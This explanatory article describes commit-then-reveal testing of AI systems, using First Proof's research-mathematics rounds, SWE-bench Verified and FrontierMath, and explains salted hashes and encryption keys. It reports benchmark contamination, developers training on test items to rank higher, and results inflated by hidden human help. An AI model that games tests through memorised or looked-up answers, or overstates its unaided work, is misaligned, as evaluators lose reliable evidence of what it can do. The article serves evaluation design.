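# Testing AI capability claims with encrypted answers and a scheduled release

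## What the method is and what it protects against

A commit-then-reveal test evaluates AI systems on questions whose answers only a small group has seen. The organisers first settle the answers, then publish the questions with an encrypted copy of the answers. They make the answers readable on a date they announced in advance. Until then, anyone may try an AI system on the published questions.

First Proof, a series of tests on research mathematics, used this method in its first round. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished research, and the same week they posted the encrypted answers on the project's website. They released the answers on 13 February at 11:59 pm Pacific Time. Most of the questions were lemmas, minor theorems proved on the way to a larger result, and the organisers had a proof of roughly five pages or less for each. In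 *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) invited the public to experiment before the answers were released and to share complete transcripts of their exchanges with AI systems.

The procedure changed in the second round, in June 2026, when Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the AI systems themselves (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). A third round with five systems followed in October, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

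Part of the motive was distrust of results from the companies selling the systems. Daniel Spielman, a Yale professor and one of the eleven, complained in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that company employees write almost all the papers about people using these models, and that they read like advertisements. Even an honest, independent examiner would have trouble with most existing tests, because of a problem called contamination.

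### Why a high score can mislead

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text, much of it copied from the web. Contamination occurs when a test question or its answer appears in that text, or in something the model can look up during the test. Any benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing systems) published on the open web is at risk of contamination.

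*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the ways test items can get into a model's training data. Web crawlers may copy the benchmark's files, and they also copy blog posts and teaching materials that explain the solutions. Some test items end up in the question-and-answer sets that developers use for later stages of training, and some developers add them on purpose to rank higher on a leaderboard. Deleting exact copies only partly helps, because paraphrases remain and keep the structure of the problem.

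The best documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real faults in open-source software, with automatic tests that decide whether a repair works. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons for no longer reporting scores on the set. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about every task over 15 turns of conversation, varying its approach to draw out whatever they had memorised. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original human repair or word-for-word details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

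Memory of this kind can decide whether a model passes. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact, published in the release notes, that the software's developers had added a parameter of that name around a certain version. A programmer with only the task description would have had no reason to choose that name.

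A model's score alone cannot determine how much of a test it solved unaided. Suppose that a model recalls or finds the answers to a share *r* of the questions and can solve a share *s* of the others. Its score is then *r* + (1 − *r*)*s*. A score of 80% fits a model with *r* = 0 and *s* = 0.8, which solved four fifths of the test unaided. It equally fits a model with *r* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.5, which recalled or found 60% of the answers and solved half of the rest.

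Even this is generous, because it treats every question as either seen or unseen. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes exposure to the test items from exposure to thousands of similar ones. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type may have to reason about the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand may need to do little more than complete a familiar pattern.

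Researchers have tried to estimate *r* after a test and subtract it, with modest success. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a systematic review of 55 studies, which found no detection method that was consistently reliable across types of contamination, stages of training and levels of tester access to the model. Most high scores may well be free of contamination, but an outsider can seldom show this.

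Web search is a second way for answers to leak, since a model can look them up without having memorized them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) sorts these leaks by severity. In the mildest cases, the search results include addresses that reveal the benchmark's name. In the most severe, the system opens a page that contains both the question and its answer, and only has to copy the answer. In mathematics, a model may find an old, forgotten proof and present it as new. Scientific American reported that one recent proof from the start-up Axiom Math turned out to be a literature search result of this kind.

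First Proof addressed this by choosing questions for which *r* should be zero, because the answers had never appeared on the internet, in talks or in any other public forum. The organisers could therefore let the AI systems search the web freely, as a working mathematician would, instead of policing what they looked up.

### The parties and the steps

Such a test has four roles. The question author writes a question and knows its answer. The organiser selects the questions, announces the rules and holds the key to the encrypted answers. The solver is a person, team or company that runs an AI system on the questions and reports the result. The referee judges whether the reported answer is right. One person can fill several roles. In First Proof's first round, ten of the eleven organisers were also question authors, and they tried two commercial AI systems on their own questions. No one served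 as referee, because grading was an informal online discussion.

The protocol relies on two tools from cryptography, encryption and hashing. Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the key, so the organiser can give everyone the encrypted file and keep the key. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even a comma in the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file except by guessing the contents and checking the guess. Guessing is easy when the whole answer is "yes" or "no", so a careful organiser adds a long random string, called a salt, to the answer before hashing it. A published string that fixes a hidden message in this way, so that anyone can later check the message against it, is called a commitment.

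In order, the steps are these:

1. The question author writes the question and a full answer, and keeps both off the internet and out of ordinary AI chats. This guards against solvers, human or machine, who have seen the answer.
2. Somebody other than the author checks the answer for mistakes, and the organiser looks for earlier publications of the same result.
3. The organiser encrypts the answers and computes their hash, so that the answers can leave the building without anyone being able to read them.
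4. The organiser publishes the questions, the encrypted answers, the hash, the rules and the release date together. From this moment the organiser can no longer change an answer without readers noticing.
5. Solvers experiment during the open period, the time between publication and release.
6. On the announced date the organiser releases the key. Readers open the copy that they already hold and check it against the hash.
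7. Referees grade what the solvers produced, with the author's answer beside them for comparison.

Steps 3 and 4 let readers check that the official answers did not change during the test. If the eleven mathematicians had kept their proofs private for a week and posted them on the 13th, the AI systems would have faced the same questions, but readers would have had to trust that nobody had altered the proofs. For example, if a company posted a proof on the fourth day, an organiser who wanted AI systems to fail could quietly settle on a stricter reading of the question, and one who wanted them to succeed could adopt the company's proof as the official answer. Several of First Proof's questions ask whether a statement is true, so a swap might need only one word. Because the encrypted copy was public from the start, readers can rule this out without having to trust the organisers. The decrypted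 file is also evidence that the question had an answer when the test began, and that nobody set an unsolved problem to make the AI systems fail.

The release date also protects against solvers who read the official answer and then claim success. A proof published on 12 February, before the release, cannot have come from the decrypted files, but one published on the 15th might have, unless its owner can show that it is older. The organiser therefore has to fix the date in advance and keep to it. An organiser who could open the answers at will could also give them to a friend early.

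### Dangers that encryption leaves in place

Encryption preserves any mistakes in the answer, so solvers may waste a week on a problem whose sealed answer is wrong. Faulty answer keys are common enough to worry about. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found material defects in 59.4% of them. Some automatic tests required implementation details that the task did not specify, and others checked for features that the description left out. The rate for all 500 tasks is presumably lower, since OpenAI audited only the ones o3 did not solve reliably. Still, three experts had already screened each of the 500 for such faults.

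The remedy is to have another expert read the answer before the organiser seals it. First Proof made this a formal step in its second round, when a single outside referee read each human solution and some authors revised theirs as a result.

Leaks are harder to deal with, because an author can leak an answer by accident, years before the test exists. Martin Hairer wrote the first First Proof question, and a short sketch of the proof had been on his homepage for some time. In the organisers' trial, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro quoted the sketch and wrongly claimed that it contained a detailed proof. The ninth question, by Joe Kileel, differs from a theorem in a 2024 paper he co-wrote mainly in asking about the fourth-order case instead of the third. In the tenth, the most awkward case, the best AI answer was correct and more efficient than the one by the question's author, Tamara Kolda. She then searched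 for the underlying idea and found it in an existing paper she had not known about.

So *r* was not quite zero. Throwing out these questions altogether would be a mistake, since the sketch on Hairer's homepage did not help the models, but a correct answer to the tenth is weaker evidence of original problem-solving than a correct answer to a question with nothing similar in the literature. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, described the first question as "contaminated" and noted that a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. Because the questions were public, the organisers could say all this openly and outsiders could look for further overlaps.

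The method also has two smaller leaks. Trying out a question on a commercial AI system sends the question to the company that runs it. First Proof's organisers switched off the option that lets companies train on their chats, but Abouzaid and colleagues report that Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. Encryption hides only the organisers' answers, so during the open period nothing stops one solver from posting a proof that another solver's system then finds by searching the web.

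Hidden human help did the most damage to the first round of First Proof. The rules excluded human mathematical input, but solvers worked in private and the organisers could not enforce the rule. Howlett reported that several outside entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked, and OpenAI said that its in-house models had worked with "expert feedback" from human mathematicians. Encrypting the answer does not prevent this. It can show that a solver did not copy from the author, but the solver's own staff may be able to prove the lemma. Transcripts help a little, though they can omit failed attempts and conversations between colleagues. In their table comparing the rounds, Abouzaid and colleagues listed the autonomy of the first round's AI systems, meaning whether the mathematical ideas came from the system and not from a person steering it, as "not verified".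 This was one reason they ran the systems themselves in the second round.

### The price: questions that work once

Once the questions and answers are both public, any later model may have trained on them, so a second test with the same ten questions would suffer from the contamination that the method is meant to avoid. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks soon spread to code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, from which developers struggle to remove them.

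Replacement questions take mathematicians a long time to produce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few suitable questions a year, and they tried roughly twenty candidates before settling on ten. Human experts must then grade every proof. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) accepts that First Proof's questions resist contamination, but says that First Proof's small size and manual grading limit its use for fast evaluation.

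An alternative is to keep the questions secret and reuse them. FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, does this, though 12 sample problems were public when First Proof began. Researchers can test successive models on the same private questions, but outsiders cannot inspect the questions, look for overlaps with the literature or contest the answers, and they have to trust whoever holds the file. OpenAI paid for the work on FrontierMath and has access to a subset of the problems and solutions.

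The single-use test seems the better choice for a one-off claim that the public wants to check. It works poorly for tracking progress over time, because every round needs new questions and no two sets are equally hard. First Proof's first round called for proofs of up to five pages and its second for up to eight, so a difference in scores between the rounds may come from the questions as easily as from the systems.

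## Choosing the questions and judging whether to trust their authors

An encrypted file shows that the organiser had settled on an answer by a certain day, but not that the answer is right or the question fair. The public has to rely on the question authors for both. Outsiders take four things on trust, though some checks can reduce the trust needed.

| What outsiders take on trust | Check before publication | Check after the release |
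|---|---|---|
| A correct answer exists | An expert other than the author reads the answer against the question | Anyone can read the answer |
| The answer has not leaked | The author searches the literature and keeps the question out of AI services that store it | Readers look for earlier versions |
| The author has no stake in the result | The author declares jobs, consulting and funding | Colleagues and journalists compare the declaration with the public record |
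| Nobody picked the questions to make AI fail | The organiser fixes the selection rules before trying any AI system | The organiser publishes every candidate question and how the AI systems did on it |

### Does a correct answer exist?

In the first round, the authors vouched for their own proofs. The organisers report no outside review before they released the proofs for readers to inspect. In the second round, each author suggested the referee who checked the human solution. This is sensible in fields where few people can follow the argument, but the referee may also be a friend of the author and read less critically. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes the same step for the third round, with proofs of up to 12 pages.

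A proof can be correct and still answer only part of the question. The third problem of the second round, by Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, is an example. Each weight in a set that adds up to 1 gets its own coin toss and is kept if the coin lands heads, which happens with probability *p*. The kept weights add up to *p* on average. The question was for which values of *p* they add up to at least *p* with a probability of at least *p*, whatever the weights. Milojević and Sudakov proved this for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that proving it for every *p* up to 1/3 could be as hard as a conjecture that mathematicians have only partly resolved in almost 40 years.

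So nobody had a complete answer to the question as worded. Milojević and Sudakov explained this in a statement they wrote before the test, and the referees passed an AI answer that settled other values of *p*. But in a commit-then-reveal test, solvers would have had neither the statement nor the partial answer, and might have spent the whole open period on an unsolved problem. The referee should therefore check that the proof is valid and that the answer covers everything the question asks.

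Loose wording causes the opposite problem by letting a trivial answer count as correct. In the first round, Lauren Williams asked whether a certain kind of random process exists with a given long-run distribution. A standard recipe, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, produces such a process for any distribution by using the distribution's formula. Williams had included a sentence ruling out answers of this kind, but the best AI answers in the organisers' tests relied on the recipe anyway. Without that sentence, the organisers would have had to accept them.

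Trying a question on an AI system before publication is an easy way to find such gaps. The first-round organisers required that a one-page statement be enough for the systems to restate the question correctly before answering it. In a New York Times interview, published by The Indian Express as *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), Kolda said the AI had ignored key information in her question. She then rewrote it with more explicit instructions to give the AI a better chance.

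### Has the answer leaked?

The same trials can leak the questions. Over a few weeks, the first-round organisers put about twenty questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Pro, and to GPT-5.2 Pro once it came out. Google usually keeps chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, but Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that both companies may keep some for longer. On their reading of the terms of service, OpenAI may do so once it has separated a chat from the user's identity, and Google may keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers have read them.

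The companies received the questions and the models' attempts, while the authors tried to keep their proofs private. At worst, then, a company could have had a head start of some weeks, which is less serious than having the answers. But OpenAI later published its own attempts at these questions, and an outsider cannot tell whether anyone there had looked at the stored chats.

The second round was stricter, and authors could discuss their candidate problems with AI systems only under zero data retention, meaning that the model provider does not store what customers send. Between 23 and 30 April 2026 they tried their problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, on Gemini 3.1 Pro and on Claude Opus 4.7. They used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and allowed each model 30 minutes.

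The extra privacy made it harder to check the questions. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with zero data retention, so question authors could not try the strongest OpenAI model that the organisers would later test. The private versions were also worse at finding earlier proofs. Gilbert, who wrote a question for the second round, recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that these versions did not search the web and sometimes invented references. This step is mainly meant to find obscure papers that the author has missed, but a model without web access can recognise a published answer only if it can recall it from training.

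The authors removed two problems. One went because a model's response immediately reduced it to a result in the literature, and the other at its author's request, after an AI search found a reference from which the result followed quickly. In the first round, the organisers had also excluded any question for which an AI system revealed an earlier answer that the authors did not know about.

Even so, they missed the paper behind the tenth question. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda explains that two AI systems had given uncited solutions so similar that she suspected a published technique. A search for "subsampled kronecker product matvec", a generic description of the method, was enough to find the paper. Other organisers could do the same before they seal the answers. If two separate systems arrive at the same unusual idea, the author should look for a common source,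 and searching for the technique reveals much less than searching for the question.

Whether to drop a question depends on what is already in print. A published answer makes the question useless as a test of problem-solving. A published method, or a proof of a related result, makes the question easier and is much harder to avoid, since most mathematics builds on earlier work. Andrew Blumberg wrote in his comments on the fifth question of the first round that his own proof, written with two colleagues, closely follows the outline of an earlier paper, and so did the AI attempts. Richard Schwartz knew that his problem, the second of the second round, was a variant of a conjecture he had already proved in print, about how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. He reworded it so that a solver could not simply quote his theorem and would have to find a new proof or translate the old one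 into a different setting. Three of the four systems solved it, all by translating his proof.

Schwartz's problem still tested something, since translating a proof is real mathematical work. He had also described the connection in writing before the test, so readers could tell what a success would mean. For the first problem, it was the referees who pointed to related papers. One thought an expert who knew those papers could solve the problem in a few hours, though the authors had needed several days.

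During the first round's open period, one entrant's work probably reached another's system. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos report in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that their model brought up a very recent write-up of a theorem suspiciously close to the one it needed. They suspected a competitor had posted it, and afterwards told the model not to use any references from 2026.

### What the authors stand to gain

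The first-round organisers declared that they had received no funding for designing or running the project, that none of them had worked for or consulted with an AI company during it, and that none would do so while contributing to it. The Simons Institute, a research centre in Berkeley, hosted their planning meeting. Outsiders can check only part of such a declaration, because university employment is usually public but consulting contracts often are not.

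In the second round, the organisers set dates for the promise. Each question author agreed not to work for or advise an AI company between March and September 2026, a period that began with the selection of problems and ended more than three months after the results. Without the extra months, a company could reward a helpful author with a contract the week after publication.

The organisation itself did receive money from AI companies. Abouzaid and colleagues asked for unrestricted donations from the commercial companies whose systems they were considering for the second round. Anthropic and OpenAI donated, and money from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, was on its way. The donations pay for creating the problems and assessing the solutions, including a modest research payment to each referee. None of the money goes to the editorial board or the directors. Moskowitz, in *First Proof's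 second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that the corporate money came without conditions.

For the third round, First Proof (2026) lists the US defence research agency DARPA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI for Math Fund and Google.org as supporters. Anthropic and OpenAI again gave unrestricted donations, which the foundation used only for "scientific and outreach activities". It tested an OpenAI model and a harness from Anthropic in that round, so both companies were also entrants.

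The companies pay for their own examination, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but several things limit the risk of bias here. The donors compete with one another, so a bias in favour of one would hurt the others. The organisers publish the problems, human solutions, AI solutions and referee reports, so outsiders can redo the judgement. The foundation is a registered charity and says it publishes full reports of its expenses. Over time, though, an organisation that needs the same donors every few months may hesitate to announce a result or adopt a rule that would make all of them leave. A pooled fund with fixed payments for several rounds would reduce that risk.

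Authors can also have a non-financial stake in the results. According to The Indian Express, the first-round organisers hoped their work would temper claims that AI was "solving" mathematics, which might scare off students and research funders. Mathematicians have obvious reasons to want AI to do badly. Gilbert describes a good deal of "us vs them" feeling at the second-round workshop, and says that its one junior faculty member was the most openly frightened. She compares AI companies' involvement in such tests to drug companies sponsoring research or designing trials. The comparison is fair, but the mathematicians who write the questions may also be biased against AI.

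A consulting ban does nothing about this, but having many authors with different views helps. The first-round organisers also limited each member to one question. With ten authors and ten questions, one biased, careless or indiscreet author can then spoil only a tenth of the test.

There is no settled view on whether authors should be paid. Elsewhere, mathematicians who write test problems sometimes receive about $5,000 for each. Abouzaid turned down one such invitation in April 2025 because he wanted a broader, independent and public effort. Gilbert recalls that the second-round authors spent some time on the question of payment. Mathematicians tend to regard problems as belonging to the community and do this kind of work for only travel and food. Gilbert noted that a business would certainly pay, and that "this data is incredibly valuable".

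There is a strong case for paying question authors, because good questions are scarce and companies profit from the results. But if authors are paid only for questions that current models get wrong, they have a reason to write trick questions. A flat fee for every question that passes the referee, from a fund that the entrants do not control, would compensate authors without rewarding them for the models' success or failure.

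### Writing down the difficulty in advance

An author with a stake in the result can also misrepresent a question after the test, by calling it easy if an AI system solved it or deep if every system failed. In the second round, each author therefore had to register a statement before the test, written for mathematicians in general. It covered what was new in the argument, the proof strategy, and the problem's difficulty, for example how long the author had taken to solve it. The organisers published the statements with the results.

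Some authors also registered a forecast. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60 to 70% chance of finding the right answer and the right construction for their problem, and a 40 to 50% chance of verifying the construction clearly and correctly. None of the four systems passed. Four failures on one problem are not enough to show that the forecast was wrong, but Payne and Wang could not later claim that they had expected the systems to fail.

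The statements also showed that human effort is a poor guide to what AI finds hard. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy described their result as taking four or five months of serious work, and two systems produced essentially flawless proofs of it. Larry Guth spent about a third of his working time over two weeks on his proposition, and no system made substantial progress on it. Sucharit Sarkar and his co-authors needed only a few hours for theirs, and all four systems solved it. Williams told Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that she doubted the unsolved problems were necessarily harder and thought they tended to be further from anything in the existing literature. If that explains the results, authors should also list the closest published results they know of, which is easier to check than an estimate of difficulty.

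In a commit-then-reveal test, the organiser has to encrypt these statements together with the answers, because they give the answers away. For example, Slaman and Kalociński had asked whether a certain kind of structure exists, and their statement reveals that it does. The published reports print the statements next to the problems, so anyone who reuses the problems has to remove the statements first. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a later test on the third-round problems, in which the developers ran their own harness and left the statements out of the input so that the system would not see the intended answers.

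### Picking questions that AI cannot solve

Every first-round question had to fit on a page, have a proof of about five pages or less, and already have a solution that its author was willing to release. The organisers' description of the questions as a sample from the true distribution of questions that mathematicians are working on is therefore too strong. Some of the filters favoured the AI systems. Abouzaid said that the organisers avoided questions that depended on a picture because the systems were notoriously bad at visual reasoning, and that they would have included one if they had wanted to be adversarial.

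Another filter favours the humans, because the organiser can only encrypt an answer if someone has already solved the question. The authors therefore automatically score ten out of ten, each on a problem they chose and with as much time as they needed. This means the humans could not have lost the comparison in the headline of Castelvecchi's article, which has humans outperforming AI.

The organiser's own trial of the AI systems can do more harm than any other filter. Suppose an organiser tries a model on 100 candidate questions, drops the 50 it solves and publishes the other 50. If the model gives the same answers when the test begins, it scores zero. It would also have scored zero if it had solved 5 or 90 of the candidates. The score reflects the organiser's choice of questions, so it doesn't measure how good the model is.

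Models vary from one attempt to the next, which softens the effect without removing it. Let *q* be the probability that the model solves a given question in one attempt. The question then survives one trial with probability 1 − *q*, and the model's expected score on the surviving questions is

E[*q*(1 − *q*)] / E[1 − *q*],

where E stands for the average over all the candidates. Suppose half the candidates have *q* = 0.8 and half have *q* = 0.2. On the full list the model would average 50%. The trial removes four fifths of the easy questions and only one fifth of the hard ones, so four out of five survivors are hard, and the expected score falls to 32%.

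The trial also distorts comparisons with models that the organiser never tried. Suppose two models each solve 50 of the 100 candidates, with 40 of those in common. If the organiser screens with the first model and drops the 50 it solved, the second solves 10 of the remaining 50. The test then shows 0% for the first and 20% for the second, although each solved 50% of the original candidates. Successes on a screened set still show that a system can solve problems on which the screening models failed.

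Screening did less harm in the first round than it might have, since none of the four selection criteria required the models to fail. The criteria covered earlier answers, one-page statements, one question per member, and the authors' agreement to release a human proof of the right length in time. When the organisers tested the models on 4 and 5 February, they got an essentially correct answer to Kileel's question and a correct one to Kolda's, but they kept both questions in the set.

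The organisers tried about twenty questions to find the boundary between what the models could and could not solve. Their failure to report how the models did on the ten or so rejected questions is a weakness. The models solved two of the ten published questions, so their success rate on all twenty could have been anywhere from 10%, if they failed on every rejected question, to 60%, if they solved all of them. The remark that the best public systems "struggle to answer many of our questions" is true of the ten published questions but cannot be generalised to research mathematics as a whole.

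In the second round, the organisers disclosed that the models in the April trials had solved none of the ten chosen problems, so those models' failures on the ten are not a finding. The organisers did not enter these models on their own, but one of the four systems they tested, Princeton's Momus, was built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been in the trials. The other three systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which had not. Momus came last. The selection may have contributed to this, although Momus also had technical faults, and a harness that runs for hours can solve problems that its base model cannot solve in 30 minutes. Ten questions are too few to separate these causes.

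The authors had prepared about twenty problems, and only two were dropped at the trial stage, both because they were too close to published results. The organisers then chose among the rest for balance across fields, regions and perceived difficulty. Gilbert's account suggests that they may also have considered how soon AI might solve a problem. The models had struggled with one step of her problem in combinatorics, but OpenAI was announcing so many results in that field that she expected AI to solve the step soon. Her problem went into the smaller set for public experiments, which the organisers did not grade formally.

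Dropping problems that reduce to known results is defensible if the test is about original problem-solving. It also removes the problems that AI systems handle best, since Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems did well when a problem resembled something in the literature. A mathematician who asks an AI system for help would be glad to learn that a lemma follows from a published theorem, so an organiser who wants to measure usefulness should keep such questions and label them.

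The cleanest remedy is to separate the checks on a question from the choice of questions. The organiser can write down the reasons for excluding a question, then use AI trials to find ambiguous wording and published answers. If more candidate questions pass than the test needs, the organiser can choose among them at random. After the release, the organiser should publish the whole list of candidates with the trial results, so that readers can calculate each model's score on everything it attempted. Models used in the screening should be listed in a separate column or left out of the comparison.

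### When the questions stay private

With a private collection such as Epoch AI's FrontierMath, outsiders have to trust the organiser on all four points in the table above. A dispute over funding in January 2025 showed how fragile that trust can be. OpenAI had reported a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model, and it became widely known only around that time that OpenAI had paid for the collection.

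Epoch AI's reply, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 questions. OpenAI also had the statements and solutions, except for a set of 50 questions that Epoch AI was holding back. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that the contract had barred the organisation from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quotes him conceding that "our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work". Some of the question authors had therefore written problems for an AI company without knowing it. First Proof's authors knew who would see their questions, although in the first round they had to rely on the AI companies' privacy settings.

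OpenAI promised verbally not to train its models on the questions. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter advised Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. A written agreement would have been better, but outsiders still could not have checked whether OpenAI kept to it.

The 50 held-back questions are a more useful safeguard. If a model scores much higher on the questions its maker has seen than on the held-back ones, readers have reason to suspect that it was trained on the first group. But a set of 50 is too small to reveal a modest advantage. For a model that can solve 30% of such questions, the score on the set varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The set was also not ready when OpenAI announced its score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician,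 believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-back questions.

Errors in the questions turned out to be the larger problem. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the collection and announced in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that it had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to a breakdown on systems-analysis.ru, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all the problems, and most of the collection had been complete for more than a year.

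This is a warning for anyone who plans to seal answers after a single expert has read them. The figure does not apply directly to First Proof, because the formats differ. A FrontierMath answer is a number or formula that a computer compares with the stored one, so a correct solver is marked wrong if the stored answer is wrong. First Proof's referees read a complete proof and can compare it with the author's. If the two contradict each other, at least one must contain an error that somebody can find.

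## Encrypting the answers so that nobody can read or change them

Even with sound questions and honest authors, a test fails if solvers can read the answers early or the organiser can secretly replace them. Preventing this requires two properties, which cryptographers call hiding and binding. A sealed answer is hidden if nobody can learn anything about it from what the organiser publishes before the release. It is binding if the organiser cannot later pass off a different answer as the original. An answer locked in the organiser's desk is hidden but not binding, because the organiser could swap it, while one printed in a newspaper is binding but not hidden.

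A method of sealing answers is hiding if the published string reveals nothing about the answer. For example, if the organiser tosses a coin to choose whether to seal "true" or "false", a solver who studies the string must be unable to do better than guess. The method is binding if nobody with realistic computing power can find two different answers that both fit the string.

### Committing with a salted hash

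The simplest tool with both properties is a hash of the answer and a salt:

*c* = SHA-256(*r* || *m*)

In this formula *m* is the answer file and *r* is the salt (it no longer stands for the share of leaked answers). The two bars mean that the organiser joins salt and answer end to end. SHA-256 is a standard hash function with an output of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The output *c* is the commitment. The procedure has three steps:

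1. To commit, the organiser has a computer generate 128 random bits as the salt, calculates *c* and publishes it. The salt and the answer stay secret.
2. To open the commitment, the organiser publishes *r* and *m* on the release date.
3. To check it, any reader calculates SHA-256(*r* || *m*) and compares all 64 characters with the published *c*.

CommitProof's *The Commit-Reveal Scheme* describes a commercial version that runs in a web browser and adds the salt after the text instead of before it. The salt has 16 random characters, or about 95 bits if they are letters and digits. That is enough, but an organiser gains nothing by keeping the salt short.

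The commitment is binding because nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but the best general method of finding one needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far beyond any computer. ProofLedger, a company that sells proofs of date, goes too far when it says on its website that "the math forbids it".

The rules should fix the length of the salt. Otherwise an organiser who committed to a salt ending in 9 and the answer 17 could later claim that the salt ended in 91 and the answer was 7, because the joined text ends in 917 either way. The organiser should also keep the exact file that was hashed and put later corrections or comments in a separate one. Exporting a PDF again from the same source usually changes the hash, even if the text is the same, because the software writes the export time into the file.

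### Why short answers need a salt

Without a salt, a solver can recover a short answer from its hash by guessing. The SHA-256 hash of the two characters 42, for example, begins 73475cb4. A solver who knows that the answer is a whole number below one million can hash every number from 0 to 999,999 and look for a match, which takes an ordinary laptop about a second.

People still publish hashes of secrets that are easy to guess. CodeHawks' *SNARKeling Treasure Hunt* (2026), a finding from a contest in which reviewers look for faults in software, describes a treasure hunt whose players had to prove that they knew a secret. The hashes of the secrets were public, and the secrets were whole numbers from 1 to 10. According to the finding, a laptop could recover them in milliseconds, so a player could claim the treasure without searching for it.

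A random 128-bit salt makes the same search impractical. Even a solver who suspects that the answer is 42 has to try every possible salt to confirm it, and there are 2¹²⁸ of them, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Trying them all at a trillion guesses per second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

Unsalted hashes also show when two files are identical. For example, Ramanujan Machine (2026), which organised the Ramanujan Challenge, a July 2026 test on formulas for mathematical constants, listed the SHA-256 hash of every submission on its website. Two hashes from 16 and 20 July appear again on 24 July under the same entrant's name, so anyone can tell that the entrant sent the same two files twice. This is harmless in a list of submissions, but in a set of sealed true-or-false answers, identical hashes would sort the questions into two groups, and solving one question would reveal the answers to all the others.

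Each question therefore needs its own salt. If all the answers share one, opening the first commitment reveals the salt, and solvers can then guess the remaining answers as easily as if there were no salt.

A five-page proof is much harder to guess than a number because nobody can reproduce its wording by trial and error, but salting it is still worthwhile. Without a salt, anyone with a leaked draft can hash it and find out whether it is the official answer.

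### Why the password matters as much

An encrypted file is open to the same attack when its key comes from a password. A website can lock an account after a few wrong attempts, but anyone who has downloaded a PDF or ZIP file can try passwords on it for as long as they like. In a write-up of a hacking contest from 2021, Lyell describes using John the Ripper, a free program that tries passwords automatically, to open a ZIP file whose password was `passwd`.

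A computer making a million guesses per second could try all of the roughly 309 million passwords of six lower-case letters in about five minutes, and guessing programs try well-known passwords first. Trying all 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters would take 2.4 days at that speed, which is less than First Proof's eight-day open period. Many file formats deliberately slow down each guess, but a solver can make up for that by using more computers.

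The remedy is a password that a computer generates at random. Twenty-two random letters and digits have more than 128 bits of entropy. Nobody has to remember the password, so it can be as long as the organiser likes. Before a password-cracking contest, the security company KoreLogic (2013) posted the contest files encrypted with "long random passphrases", and it later published the passphrases on the same page. The one for professional teams has 60 letters and digits, or about 357 bits if they are random.

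Even with a strong key, an organiser who encrypts ten answers separately can accidentally reveal information about them. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, needs both a key and a public value called a nonce. *Performance Evaluation and Modeling of Cryptographic Libraries for MPI Communications* (2020) explains that a nonce must be used at most once per key. If two files share both key and nonce, a solver can combine them to cancel out the encryption, leaving the difference between the two answers. Established programs choose a fresh nonce for every file, but a hastily written script may not.

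### One encrypted file, two answers

Encrypting a file may not fix its contents, because the organiser chooses the key and, with some methods, more than one key may work.

A cipher can hide an answer perfectly without binding the organiser to it. Suppose the answer is T for "true" or F for "false", and the organiser encrypts it by moving it a secret number of places along the alphabet. T moved 5 places becomes Y, and so does F moved 19 places. The organiser publishes Y. If the organiser picked the number at random from 0 to 25, solvers learn nothing about the answer from the Y. But on the release date, the organiser can announce 5 as the key to make the answer "true", or 19 to make it "false".

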